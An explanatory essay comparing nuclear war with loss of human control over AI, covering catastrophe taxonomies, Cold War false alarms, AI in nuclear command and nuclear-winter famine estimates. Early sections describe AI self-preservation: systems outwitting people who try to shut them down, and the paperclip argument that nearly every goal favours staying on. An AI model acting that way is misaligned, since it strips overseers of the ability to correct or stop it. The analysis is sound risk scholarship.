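# Nuclear war and loss of control to AI: comparing a fast and a slow catastrophe

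## Why nuclear war and AI are compared, and what fast and slow mean

Scientists, officials and journalists now regularly name nuclear war and the loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI) together as threats to civilisation. The two threats differ in speed. A handful of leaders could decide within minutes to start a nuclear war, whereas people might lose control of AI either in a sudden crisis or over years, through ordinary choices by firms, voters and governments.

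The best-known comparison of AI with nuclear war is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. Its signatories called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not sign. In a preamble more than twice as long as the statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that they kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted to open up discussion.

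The statement was so short that its signatories agreed only on how much attention the danger deserves, not on how AI would kill people or how long it would take. The Center for AI Safety went further than the statement. Its headline described the risk as "on scale with nuclear war", and its director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted people to discuss AI the way nuclear scientists had discussed the bomb before anyone built it. The comparison also gave him some hope, because the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

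By 2026 the comparison was common, though the people who made it often had different AI dangers in mind. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Chicago scientists founded in 1945, keeps a symbolic Doomsday Clock on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. In January 2026, its Science and Security Board moved the hands closer to midnight than ever before. The board's statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), lists AI beside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. Its companion text, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), describes the board's worries about AI, all of which involve AI making another danger worse: software that advises commanders on the use of nuclear weapons, faked images and disinformation, and the design of new pathogens.

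In October a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* sorted hundreds of threats into four tiers. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* reports that the commission put nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI in the top tier, for threats that could end the human species this century, and climate change and natural pandemics one tier lower. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that the likelihood of both top-tier threats remains low. Malicious use means that a person controls the AI, so the commission's pairing, too, differs from one of nuclear war and loss of control to AI.

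In September, the columnist Andreas Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* borrowed Oppenheimer's picture of America and the Soviet Union as two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life, and the strategist Thomas Schelling's picture of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Both fit rival companies, or the United States and China, racing to build better AI. But both show people handling a technology that has no aims of its own, and Kluth thinks they stop fitting once AI models become players themselves.

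### What losing control of AI would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which can write, program, analyse images and plan rather than do one narrow job. A frontier system of 2023 no longer counts as one in 2026. Many people know these systems as chatbots, which answer a message and then wait. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code and the internet. If someone asks an agent to repair a faulty program, the agent opens the files, runs the program, reads the error, searches for a fix, changes the code and tries again, without being told how. Agents matter so much to the question of control because no person chooses each step.

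Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their lives. If an engineer loses track of one agent for an hour and then switches it off, that is an accident, perhaps a serious one, but it isn't loss of control because people can still stop the system. People might lose control because a powerful system outwits those who try to shut it down. They might also lose it through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step and they lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any struggle or planned takeover. The definition doesn't specify how badly things end, since people could lose control and go on living, even comfortably.

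Public debate tends to blur these outcomes. Researchers and executives often quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them use "doom" to mean extinction, others the collapse of civilisation, and others the loss of control. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the figure at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, regards every such number as a wild guess and thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Nobody can tell how far the two men disagree unless both say which outcome they mean.

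### Kinds of catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Much hangs on the word "permanently". A civilisational catastrophe is harm that wrecks the institutions and supplies on which most people depend, whether or not recovery is possible. A nuclear war that burned the great cities and ruined harvests for years would be a civilisational catastrophe from its first weeks. Whether it was also an existential one would depend on the survivors, and on whether their descendants could rebuild. (The Lancet commission's second tier, "major catastrophic threats", is a looser category than either. It takes in smoking and obesity, which kill a great many people and leave civilisation standing.)

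The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early attempt to sort existential catastrophes in his paper *Existential Risks* (2002). He proposed four classes:

- Bangs are sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that wipe out intelligent life from Earth.
- Crunches leave humans alive but permanently block them from developing into what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a future in which technology has carried people far beyond their present abilities.
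- Shrieks lead to some form of posthumanity, but only a narrow and undesirable part of what was possible.
- Whimpers begin with a flourishing posthuman civilisation, which then drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until almost everything of value has gone.

In Bostrom's scheme, only bangs and whimpers clearly differ in speed. Crunches and shrieks differ in what remains afterwards, and either could come quickly or slowly. Bostrom classed nuclear holocaust as a bang, along with a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. This early scheme therefore treated both nuclear war and runaway AI as fast catastrophes, and slow ruin as mainly a problem for the distant future.

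In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes fast from slow AI catastrophes. A fast, or decisive, catastrophe happens through a single abrupt event. Kasirzadeh gives the usual argument for this risk in Bostrom's systematic form, though she credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and others with introducing the ideas. The argument has two premises. The first is that a system's intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system might pursue almost any goal, even a foolish one. The second is that nearly every goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and gather resources. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence tasked with making paperclips kills people without malice, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

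An accumulative catastrophe happens through many smaller harms that weaken society until it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh's examples include disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, which most researchers treat as social problems and discuss separately from extinction. She argues that these harms worsen one another and weaken institutions, markets and trust, until a modest shock that a healthier society would have withstood causes a collapse. The collapse could therefore come quickly even after a slow decline, and people who saw only the collapse might mistake it for a decisive catastrophe.

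Toby Ord, a philosopher whose work on existential risk Kasirzadeh quotes, seems to rule out accumulative catastrophes. He takes a catastrophe to be one decisive event, not a combination of events "that is bad in sum", and holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". The dispute is partly about a word, since Ord says he is adopting the usual sense of "catastrophe". But he also describes the decisive moment as the point at which humanity failed, and a slow decline has such a point too, the last day on which people could still have turned back. That day need not be dramatic, and nobody need notice it at the time. If this reading is right, his view and Kasirzadeh's can both be true of the same history.

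### Three speeds

The words "fast" and "slow" are used for three different speeds, and a catastrophe can be fast in one sense and slow in another. The first is how quickly harm follows its cause. The second is how soon events reach the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent the outcome. The third is how quickly people can respond, including the time they need to agree that something is wrong.

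How quickly a hazard does damage is different from how long people have to prevent it. An asteroid does its damage in an instant, but astronomers might spot it decades ahead, which would give a space agency years to deflect it. Asbestos fibres often take decades to cause disease, but a worker who has breathed them in cannot get them out again, so the point of no return may come decades before the first symptom.

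A little notation makes the relation exact. Let *R* be the date on which people recognise a danger, *D* the time they need to act on it, and *N* the date of the point of no return. They can prevent the outcome only if

*R* + *D* < *N*.

The interval from *R* to *N* is the response window, and people need it to be longer than *D*. The date when the harm begins is not part of this condition, but it matters indirectly because people often recognise a danger only when it begins to hurt them. In those cases, if the harm begins after the point of no return, people recognise the danger too late to respond, however slowly the harm unfolds.

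Nuclear war starts fast in every sense. A country cannot recall its ballistic missiles once it has launched them, the warheads arrive within the hour, and the leaders on the other side have minutes to decide what to do. The famine that might follow would take far longer. With AI, all three speeds are uncertain. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, the engineer Masoud Makrehchi (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology because both have "one-way doors", including, for AI, autonomous agents that act against human aims. But he thinks AI spreads so much faster that treaties like those that helped to contain nuclear weapons may come too late. Elsewhere he suggests judging the speed of change by how well institutions cope with it. AI resembles earlier technological revolutions if labour markets, schools and law adapt to it within years, but it breaks the pattern if it overwhelms them within months.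 By that test, AI could change too fast for a parliament to cope even if the change seems slow to programmers.

When commentators call AI fast, they often mean that the systems are improving quickly. Rapid progress does not determine how soon harm would arrive or become permanent, but it can bring the point of no return closer while officials are still studying older systems.

### What researchers have drawn from the nuclear case

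Scholars were drawing lessons about AI from nuclear history well before newspapers made the comparison. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 English-language studies that explicitly use the nuclear domain to learn about governing AI. Hatz found the studies by searching academic databases and the web, and sorted them into four problem areas.

Some of the studies concern the early development of a powerful technology, especially the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945. Katja Grace examined the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign to persuade his colleagues to keep fission research secret, and found that it had limited or ambiguous success at best. Ord looked at how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. He concluded that AI developers should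 not put off safety research until just before they reach powerful AI, because ideas would leak, rivals would be close behind, and little time would remain. This is an argument about response windows, although Ord does not use the term.

Another group works on international security and strategy, and borrows theories of arms races and deterrence. Deterrence means preventing an act by credibly threatening to make the actor lose more than it gains. Stafford and colleagues, for example, modelled a race between AI developers and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Hatz's remaining areas are international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Writers on institutions often discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but most doubt that governments could copy it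 for AI. Those who study domestic regulation are more optimistic about drawing on nuclear power, where operators must show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed limit and engineers report and investigate accidents.

Hatz accepts most of the differences between bombs and AI models but rejects critics' conclusion that nuclear lessons can't apply to AI, because researchers seldom use the analogy to copy a policy outright. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that let them state exactly how the AI case differs. They also draw warnings, including from the differences, as when a scholar works out why a measure that succeeded with uranium would fail with software. Finally, they use the analogy to find bold options. Statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed international ownership of all dangerous nuclear work, which makes similar ideas about AI harder to dismiss as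 absurd.

This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but weaker evidence that the ideas are right. Hatz selected studies that already drew recommendations from nuclear history, so her review can show how researchers used the comparison, but not that they learned more from it than they would have from aviation or climate change. She also repeats two cautions from the studies, that there has been only one nuclear age and that nobody can rerun it to see which decisions mattered. She adds her own worry about timing. As AI has advanced, researchers have moved from studying the scientists of the 1940s to studying the treaties and inspectors of later decades, and the most relevant part of nuclear history may change faster than they can study it. She discusses speed mostly in this sense, as the pace of AI progress. Her four areas concern how governments should manage the two technologies,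 not how quickly either catastrophe would unfold or when it would become too late to stop.

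## The false alarms of 1979 and 1983: stopping a nuclear war in minutes

A Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the American coast could take far less. In that time, American officers had to detect the launch, decide whether the warning was real and reach the president, who then had to choose a response.

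Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described to the Senate Armed Services Committee how the United States would detect an attack. Satellites would first detect the infrared glow of the rocket motors. Coastal radars would detect submarine missiles within minutes of launch, and northern radars would detect ICBMs several minutes later. The satellites register heat and the radars track a solid object, so a fault that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15. An older system for detecting submarine missiles gave three to seven minutes.

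Officers judged the data in a series of conference calls. Four command posts took part, including those of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon. The first call was a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and crews took the first steps to get aircraft out of danger. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980. Robert Gates, later a defence secretary, put the president's share of the half hour at three to seven minutes.

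### Launch under attack

The president has so little time because American war plans include launch under attack, the option of firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The enemy knows where the ICBM silos are, so a president who waits for proof of an attack may lose the missiles in them.

Waiting exposes a false alarm, because the warheads never land. A false alarm can be caught before launch if *R* + *D* < *N*, where *R* is the moment someone recognises that the alarm is false, *D* is the time it takes to tell whoever could order a launch, and *N* is the moment the missiles leave their silos. If a leader is willing to absorb a first strike before launching, *N* falls after the expected time of impact, and by then everyone knows that nothing has exploded. If the policy is to launch under attack, *N* falls before that time, so officers have to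 find the error within minutes and from sensor data alone.

Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, argued that the option to launch on warning adds nothing to deterrence. Even if Russia destroyed all 450 American ICBMs, the submarines at sea would still carry about 1,050 warheads, and Wright found it absurd to think that Russia would fear 1,500 warheads but not 1,050. Officials replied that a president should have every option, and that taking missiles off alert could set off a race to put them back on alert in a crisis. Wright proposed deleting the option from the war plans, which would leave no reason to put the missiles back on alert.

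His arithmetic is persuasive, but it counts only warheads. Hart and Goldwater worried more about the command posts. Submarine missiles could destroy many of these early in a war, leaving the country dependent on whatever had taken off in time. Giving up launch under attack safely would therefore require a command system that could still send orders after an attack. But keeping the option also carries risks. According to the National Security Archive, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought that once planners adopted launch under attack in the late 1970s, they weakened older safeguards such as confirming that an attack was really happening.

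### The NORAD alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. The fullest official account is a memo from Harold Brown, the defence secretary, to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was unreal, so they began the alert procedures. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

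Officers at SAC and the Pentagon began to doubt the alarm within a minute, because what they saw did not fit a real mass attack. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had picked up none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. A Pentagon officer had meanwhile called a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. Brown reported that nobody saw a need for the final conference, which would have included the president. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a slightly longer time, with the false data running for three minutes and NORAD taking eight to be confident that there was no attack.

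Several command posts saw the same attack on their screens, but this did not confirm that it was real, because one computer system supplied all the screens. Officers could detect the error because SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data directly, without NORAD's processing.

In 1979, software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and most retellings repeat this, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. The air force then built a test centre separate from the live system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, judged that this should prevent a repeat.

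Accounts differ on how US forces responded. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert, but Wright says that missile crews did and that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, so he is the better witness on what orders went out, though he also wanted to reassure the president.

The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may describe a later one. Gates writes in his memoir that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. telling him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour, and he was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call canceled the alarm. Gates places this in November 1979, but the Arms Control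 Association dates it to 3 June 1980, when NORAD sent out another false alarm. The time of the first call fits the June date, since Hart and Goldwater record that the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused that alarm. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Officers soon dismissed the data because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. NORAD's own staff could not see what their system was sending. The repair after November would not have prevented this alarm, since the chip had nothing to do with test software.

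### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in Serpukhov-15, the bunker from which the Soviet Union monitored its early-warning satellites. The computer reported a total of five missiles launched from the United States. This was a tense time, three weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner (*Nuclear false alarm*, Physics Today, 2016).

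The satellites had in fact detected sunlight. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected as much light as possible towards the sensor. The system was only about a year old, and this may have been the first time the alignment had occurred.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, later told a reporter that he and his colleagues spent 15 seconds in shock, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. The alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. In less than five minutes he judged it false, partly on a guess. He knew the system had flaws, and he believed the United States would begin a war only with a massive strike. According to armscontrol.ru, he concluded that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He then reported a false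 alarm to his superiors.

Whether Petrov's report saved the world depends on what his superiors would have done with a different one. On the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), the nuclear scholar Pavel Podvig gives Petrov full credit for good judgement and courage but thinks the popular story wrongly assumes that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, as the United States could. Soviet geography made such a plan almost impossible, and Soviet forces aimed instead to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards. During the 1980s the country began preparing to respond faster, by launching some missiles while others were being hit, but even then it would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

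Petrov's report also had to pass through at least three command centres: the early-warning army's, the Air Defence Forces' and the General Staff's. Podvig is certain that someone there would have recognised the error. If they had all missed it, the most drastic step would have been a preliminary command that enabled the forces to retaliate.

PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, gives Petrov an even smaller role. A retired general told its author that the new satellites were still being tested and were not yet part of the decision system. Petrov's duty was to pass the alarm on, and the main warning centre would check it against other sensors. Petrov's interviews also conflict, for instance over whether he was allowed to use what the monitor operators told him. These conflicts cast more doubt on the details of his story than on its core,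 that an alarm sounded and he called it false.

If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders would not have reached the point of no return until after the supposed missiles should have landed. Even if Petrov had got it wrong, they would have seen by then that the alarm was false. But procedures show how leaders planned to act, and they might have improvised if frightened. Podvig says nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack or kept silent.

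### Why officers could stop these alarms

Both alarms began at a definite moment that everyone in the room recognised. The officers on duty doubted the computer warnings, but nobody had to persuade them that something was happening or that it mattered. The date *R* came within minutes, though it can take years to arrive in a slow catastrophe.

Responsibility for judging the alarm was also clear. NORAD's commander could end an American display conference by deciding whether a threat existed. Petrov had less authority. He could not launch missiles or stop his superiors from preparing to launch them, but he could report a false alarm even when the computer indicated a real attack. The American officers and Petrov needed only enough doubt to justify waiting, not proof that no attack was coming.

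In 1979, raw satellite and radar data provided a second source of evidence that cast doubt on the alarm. In the first minutes of the 1983 alarm, Petrov had less evidence and compared the computer's report with his idea of how a war would start. This was a weaker check, because a small attack designed to destroy the Soviet leadership might have looked much like what he saw.

Finally, no officer, ministry or company stood to gain from launching on a false alarm, which would have brought real retaliation on their own country. Leaders did fear that they would lose missiles if they waited and the alarm was real. But once officers showed that it was false, everyone had an interest in stopping. A company that suspects a fault in its most profitable AI system is in a harder position, because it may lose money and fall behind rivals by stopping, even if the suspicion is right.

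### Safeguards or luck

A near miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe but did not. People who agree on almost every detail of the 1979 false alarm still disagree about whether it shows that the safeguards work or that the world was lucky.

Brown told Carter that the November alarm had put the system under severe stress, but that the separate warning channels and the judgement of the staff had corrected the errors before they could spread. Hart and Goldwater likewise denied that the June 1980 alarms had brought the country close to war. Their figures support this view. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. They went on to a threat assessment conference only four times, and never to the conference with the president. A contributor to Warrior Maven, a defence website, adds that in nearly 40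 years of nuclear seminars he has met nobody who knows of a threat conference at which anyone asked a president to consider using nuclear weapons.

The opposing case starts with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in the 1980s that serious accidents are normal in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and where one failure quickly leads to the next, and that no designer can foresee them all. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan applied this idea to nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive reports his view that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also thinks officials learn too little from such events because they blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the system's design. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas goes further, arguing that some nuclear crises ended well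 for reasons nobody controlled, and that leaders who treat survival as proof of control become overconfident.

The record is good evidence that officers can catch a single fault in quiet times. It is much weaker evidence about two faults at once or a fault during a crisis, the cases that worried Sagan. One of the four threat assessment conferences shows how such a case might arise. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a submarine exercise, and one seemed for a time to be heading for the United States. The missiles were real, so a second sensor would have confirmed the launch. If the November simulation had appeared on the screens that day, the check that exposed it would have given a far less clear result.

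The precautions can themselves be dangerous. During the June 1980 alarm, the airborne command post for American forces in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see such a movement and raise their own alert, which the Americans would then see. An unnamed official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had read about the November alarm and written privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

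Podvig's argument doesn't fully support either side. He thinks the world was safe in 1983 mainly because Soviet planners had chosen to wait for explosions before launching, which protected it even if the officer on duty judged wrongly. On this view, safety depends more on how much time leaders allow for mistakes to be caught than on how often officers judge correctly.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

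Officers who stop one false alarm do nothing to prevent the next. If *p* is the chance of a nuclear war in any one year, the chance of a peaceful year is 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same and the years are independent, the chance of *n* peaceful years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one war is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A yearly risk of 0.5% compounds to about 33% over 80 years. The 0.5% is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the actual yearly risk. In 2008, the engineer Martin Hellman estimated that crises like the one over Cuba in 1962 carry a yearly risk of nuclear war of between 0.02% and 0.5%. Over 80 years, that would mean a risk of between just under 2% and about 33%, not counting other ways a nuclear war could start.

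The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 does little to narrow down the yearly risk. If that risk had been 0.1%, the chance of 80 years without a nuclear war would have been 92%. At 1%, it would still have been 45%. It drops to 5% or less only if the yearly risk was about 3.7% or more. The record therefore rules out the highest estimates, but it cannot settle the argument between Brown and Sagan.

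The risk also isn't constant, since repairs can lower it and bad relations can raise it. When it changes, the chance of avoiding war over a period is found by multiplying together each year's chance of peace. If the risk starts at 0.5% a year and halves every 20 years, the chance that a war ever happens is only about 14%. If it stayed at 0.5%, war would be almost certain eventually, so a lasting reduction in the risk matters more than preventing war on any one night.

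### AI and the minutes for decision

Researchers and officials now ask whether AI will leave leaders with even less time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) dismisses the most familiar fear, that a government will let a machine decide to launch, despite a widely reported King's College London study in which AI models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises. It argues that no leader would hand over the most important decision of a lifetime, and that autocrats are even less willing than elected leaders to give up power. No data from real nuclear wars exist to train such a system, and an enemy might fool it with false inputs. Researchers found no requests for nuclear decision systems among more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military. American law also calls for a human in the loop, and China and the United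 States have agreed in principle on human control.

This argument is convincing for a peacetime government that has a choice. But the Soviet Union came closer to delegation than the argument implies. It feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could give an order, so in the 1980s it developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system. If contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missile silos. Perimeter still relied on people, but far fewer of them, and Blair was uneasy about so much automation. Fear of having too little time pushed the Soviet Union towards automation, and the same fear could push governments that way again.

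AI Frontiers expects AI to make war more likely through the people who use it. Rivals may race or misread one another, fall for faked images, or get less warning. Boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and then steer towards their target, use AI-enabled guidance to fly around sensors and defences. AI Frontiers estimates that they could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide, instead of 15 to 30. Leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first idea proposed.

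Officials already faced windows that short in October 1979, when a radar wrongly reported a submarine missile off Oregon. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Heat-detecting satellites should also see the rocket that lifts a glide weapon, so glide weapons may most reduce the time for radar to confirm what the satellites saw. Officers needed that kind of second source in 1979.

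In October 2026, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that existing AI systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. Their article, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, largely agrees with the one in AI Frontiers, though its title seems to contradict it. In both accounts, people would make the fatal decision, and the danger is that AI would impair their judgement and leave them less time. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study global catastrophic risk, also look beyond the launch decision and describe six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely.

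A case from the spring of 2026 suggests how this might happen, though the details rest on unnamed sources. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* retells a CNN investigation into an American analyst who asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when an official looked more closely and found the mistake.

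As in 1979, a person stopped the operation by checking. NORAD's officers, however, could compare the false picture with raw data from satellites and radars. Someone who received only the finished report on the ship would have seen a confidently worded document with no sign that a chatbot had supplied its central claim. If militaries use AI to merge all their warning data into a single assessment, officers may get an answer sooner but have nothing to check it against.

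## Nuclear winter: the slow harm that follows a fast war

If officers failed to stop a launch, the explosions would kill people within hours. Most of the deaths might come from hunger a year or two later, many of them in countries that no missile had hit. The hunger would result from nuclear winter, years of cold and darkness caused by smoke from burning cities. The atmospheric chemists John Birks and Paul Crutzen discovered the effect in the early 1980s, and Birks described the discovery in May 2026 in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists series on nuclear winter.

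### From burning cities to famine

The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast wave breaks up buildings and starts more fires in the wreckage. If a city holds enough fuel and the weather is right, these fires can merge into a firestorm, which drives a strong column of hot air and smoke upwards. The fires could emit many times more material than the mushroom cloud contains, according to *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review that the US Congress commissioned.

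How long the smoke lasts depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes much of it out within days or weeks. The stratosphere lies above the weather, so soot that gets there can stay for years. Black soot also absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which helps keep the soot aloft. Radioactive fallout is a separate danger and does not contribute to the cooling.

The ground beneath the soot darkens at once, and the land cools quickly. Rainfall patterns shift within 10 to 14 days. The oceans respond more slowly and might stay colder for decades after the smoke has cleared.

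Cold, darkness and drought then cut harvests. *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (Jägermeyr et al., 2020) used six crop models to simulate a limited war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In the simulations, the world lost 13% of its maize and 17% of its soybeans over five years, but only 3% of its rice. Losses across the main crops reached 12% in a single year, four times the largest drop on record. PreventionWeb reports that a Penn State team estimated an 80% loss of maize after a global war that produced 165 million tonnes of soot.

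A breakdown in trade can turn a bad harvest into a famine. Governments that fear shortages stop exporting food, as some did with rice in 2007 and 2008, and countries that depend on imports run short. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models the trade network and finds that the loss of sunlight could cut food imports by 50 to 100% in many countries. *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock* (Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues, 2026) finds that cereal prices could rise more than tenfold, even though markets would reduce the harm a little.

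### How many people would starve

*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) summarises the main estimate of the death toll, which Xia, Robock and colleagues published in 2022. The 2022 team assumed six wars, each lasting a week. The first five are between India and Pakistan, and in the sixth, nuclear weapons hit the United States, Russia, China and several American allies. The team fed the soot from each war into a global climate model. They used the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight to run a crop model, and the changes in the ocean to run a fisheries model. They then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, assuming that people had eaten all stored food in the first and that countries had stopped trading food.

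| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

In the largest war, about fifteen times as many people starve as die in the attacks. Farmland cools by almost 15°C at the worst point, and crops yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war. Robock, Xia and Mian now put the famine deaths from such a war at about 6 billion. The 2022 study used the population of 2010, so most of the increase over its estimate probably reflects population growth since then.

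The assumption that trade stops accounts for much of the death toll. The same study estimates that everyone could be fed after the war with 47 million tonnes of soot if countries shared food evenly, wasted none of it and ate the crops they now feed to animals. Without these measures, that war would leave 2.5 billion people without food. People would still starve with these measures in place only after the largest war. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a submission to a United Nations panel, cites modelling in which continued trade and a rapid switch to other foods prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. These foods include seaweed, protein grown in bioreactors and crops moved to warmer regions.

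The optimistic modelling has weaknesses. Jehn wrote with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which researches such foods, and concedes that nobody clearly knows how governments would keep trading after a nuclear war. The crops themselves are also largely untested. *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment to grow staple crops in such conditions. Wheat, canola and potatoes gave usable yields in tropical conditions, but in temperate conditions the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, which the crop models did not account for.

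Nuclear winter therefore has two points of no return. The first comes when the cities burn, because nobody can remove the soot afterward. The second comes when stored food runs out, and until then people could still prevent much of the famine. Jehn puts world stocks at about nine months' supply. In the notation *R* + *D* < *N*, *R* is the day of the war and *N* comes within roughly a year. *D* includes the time to move crops, build factories and persuade frightened governments to share. Without preparation, this would almost certainly take longer than a year, so governments could use the time after the war only if they had planned beforehand.

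### How much soot would rise

All these estimates start from an assumed amount of soot in the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about how much would get there. It is the product of four quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × soot per unit of fuel × share of the soot that rises high enough.

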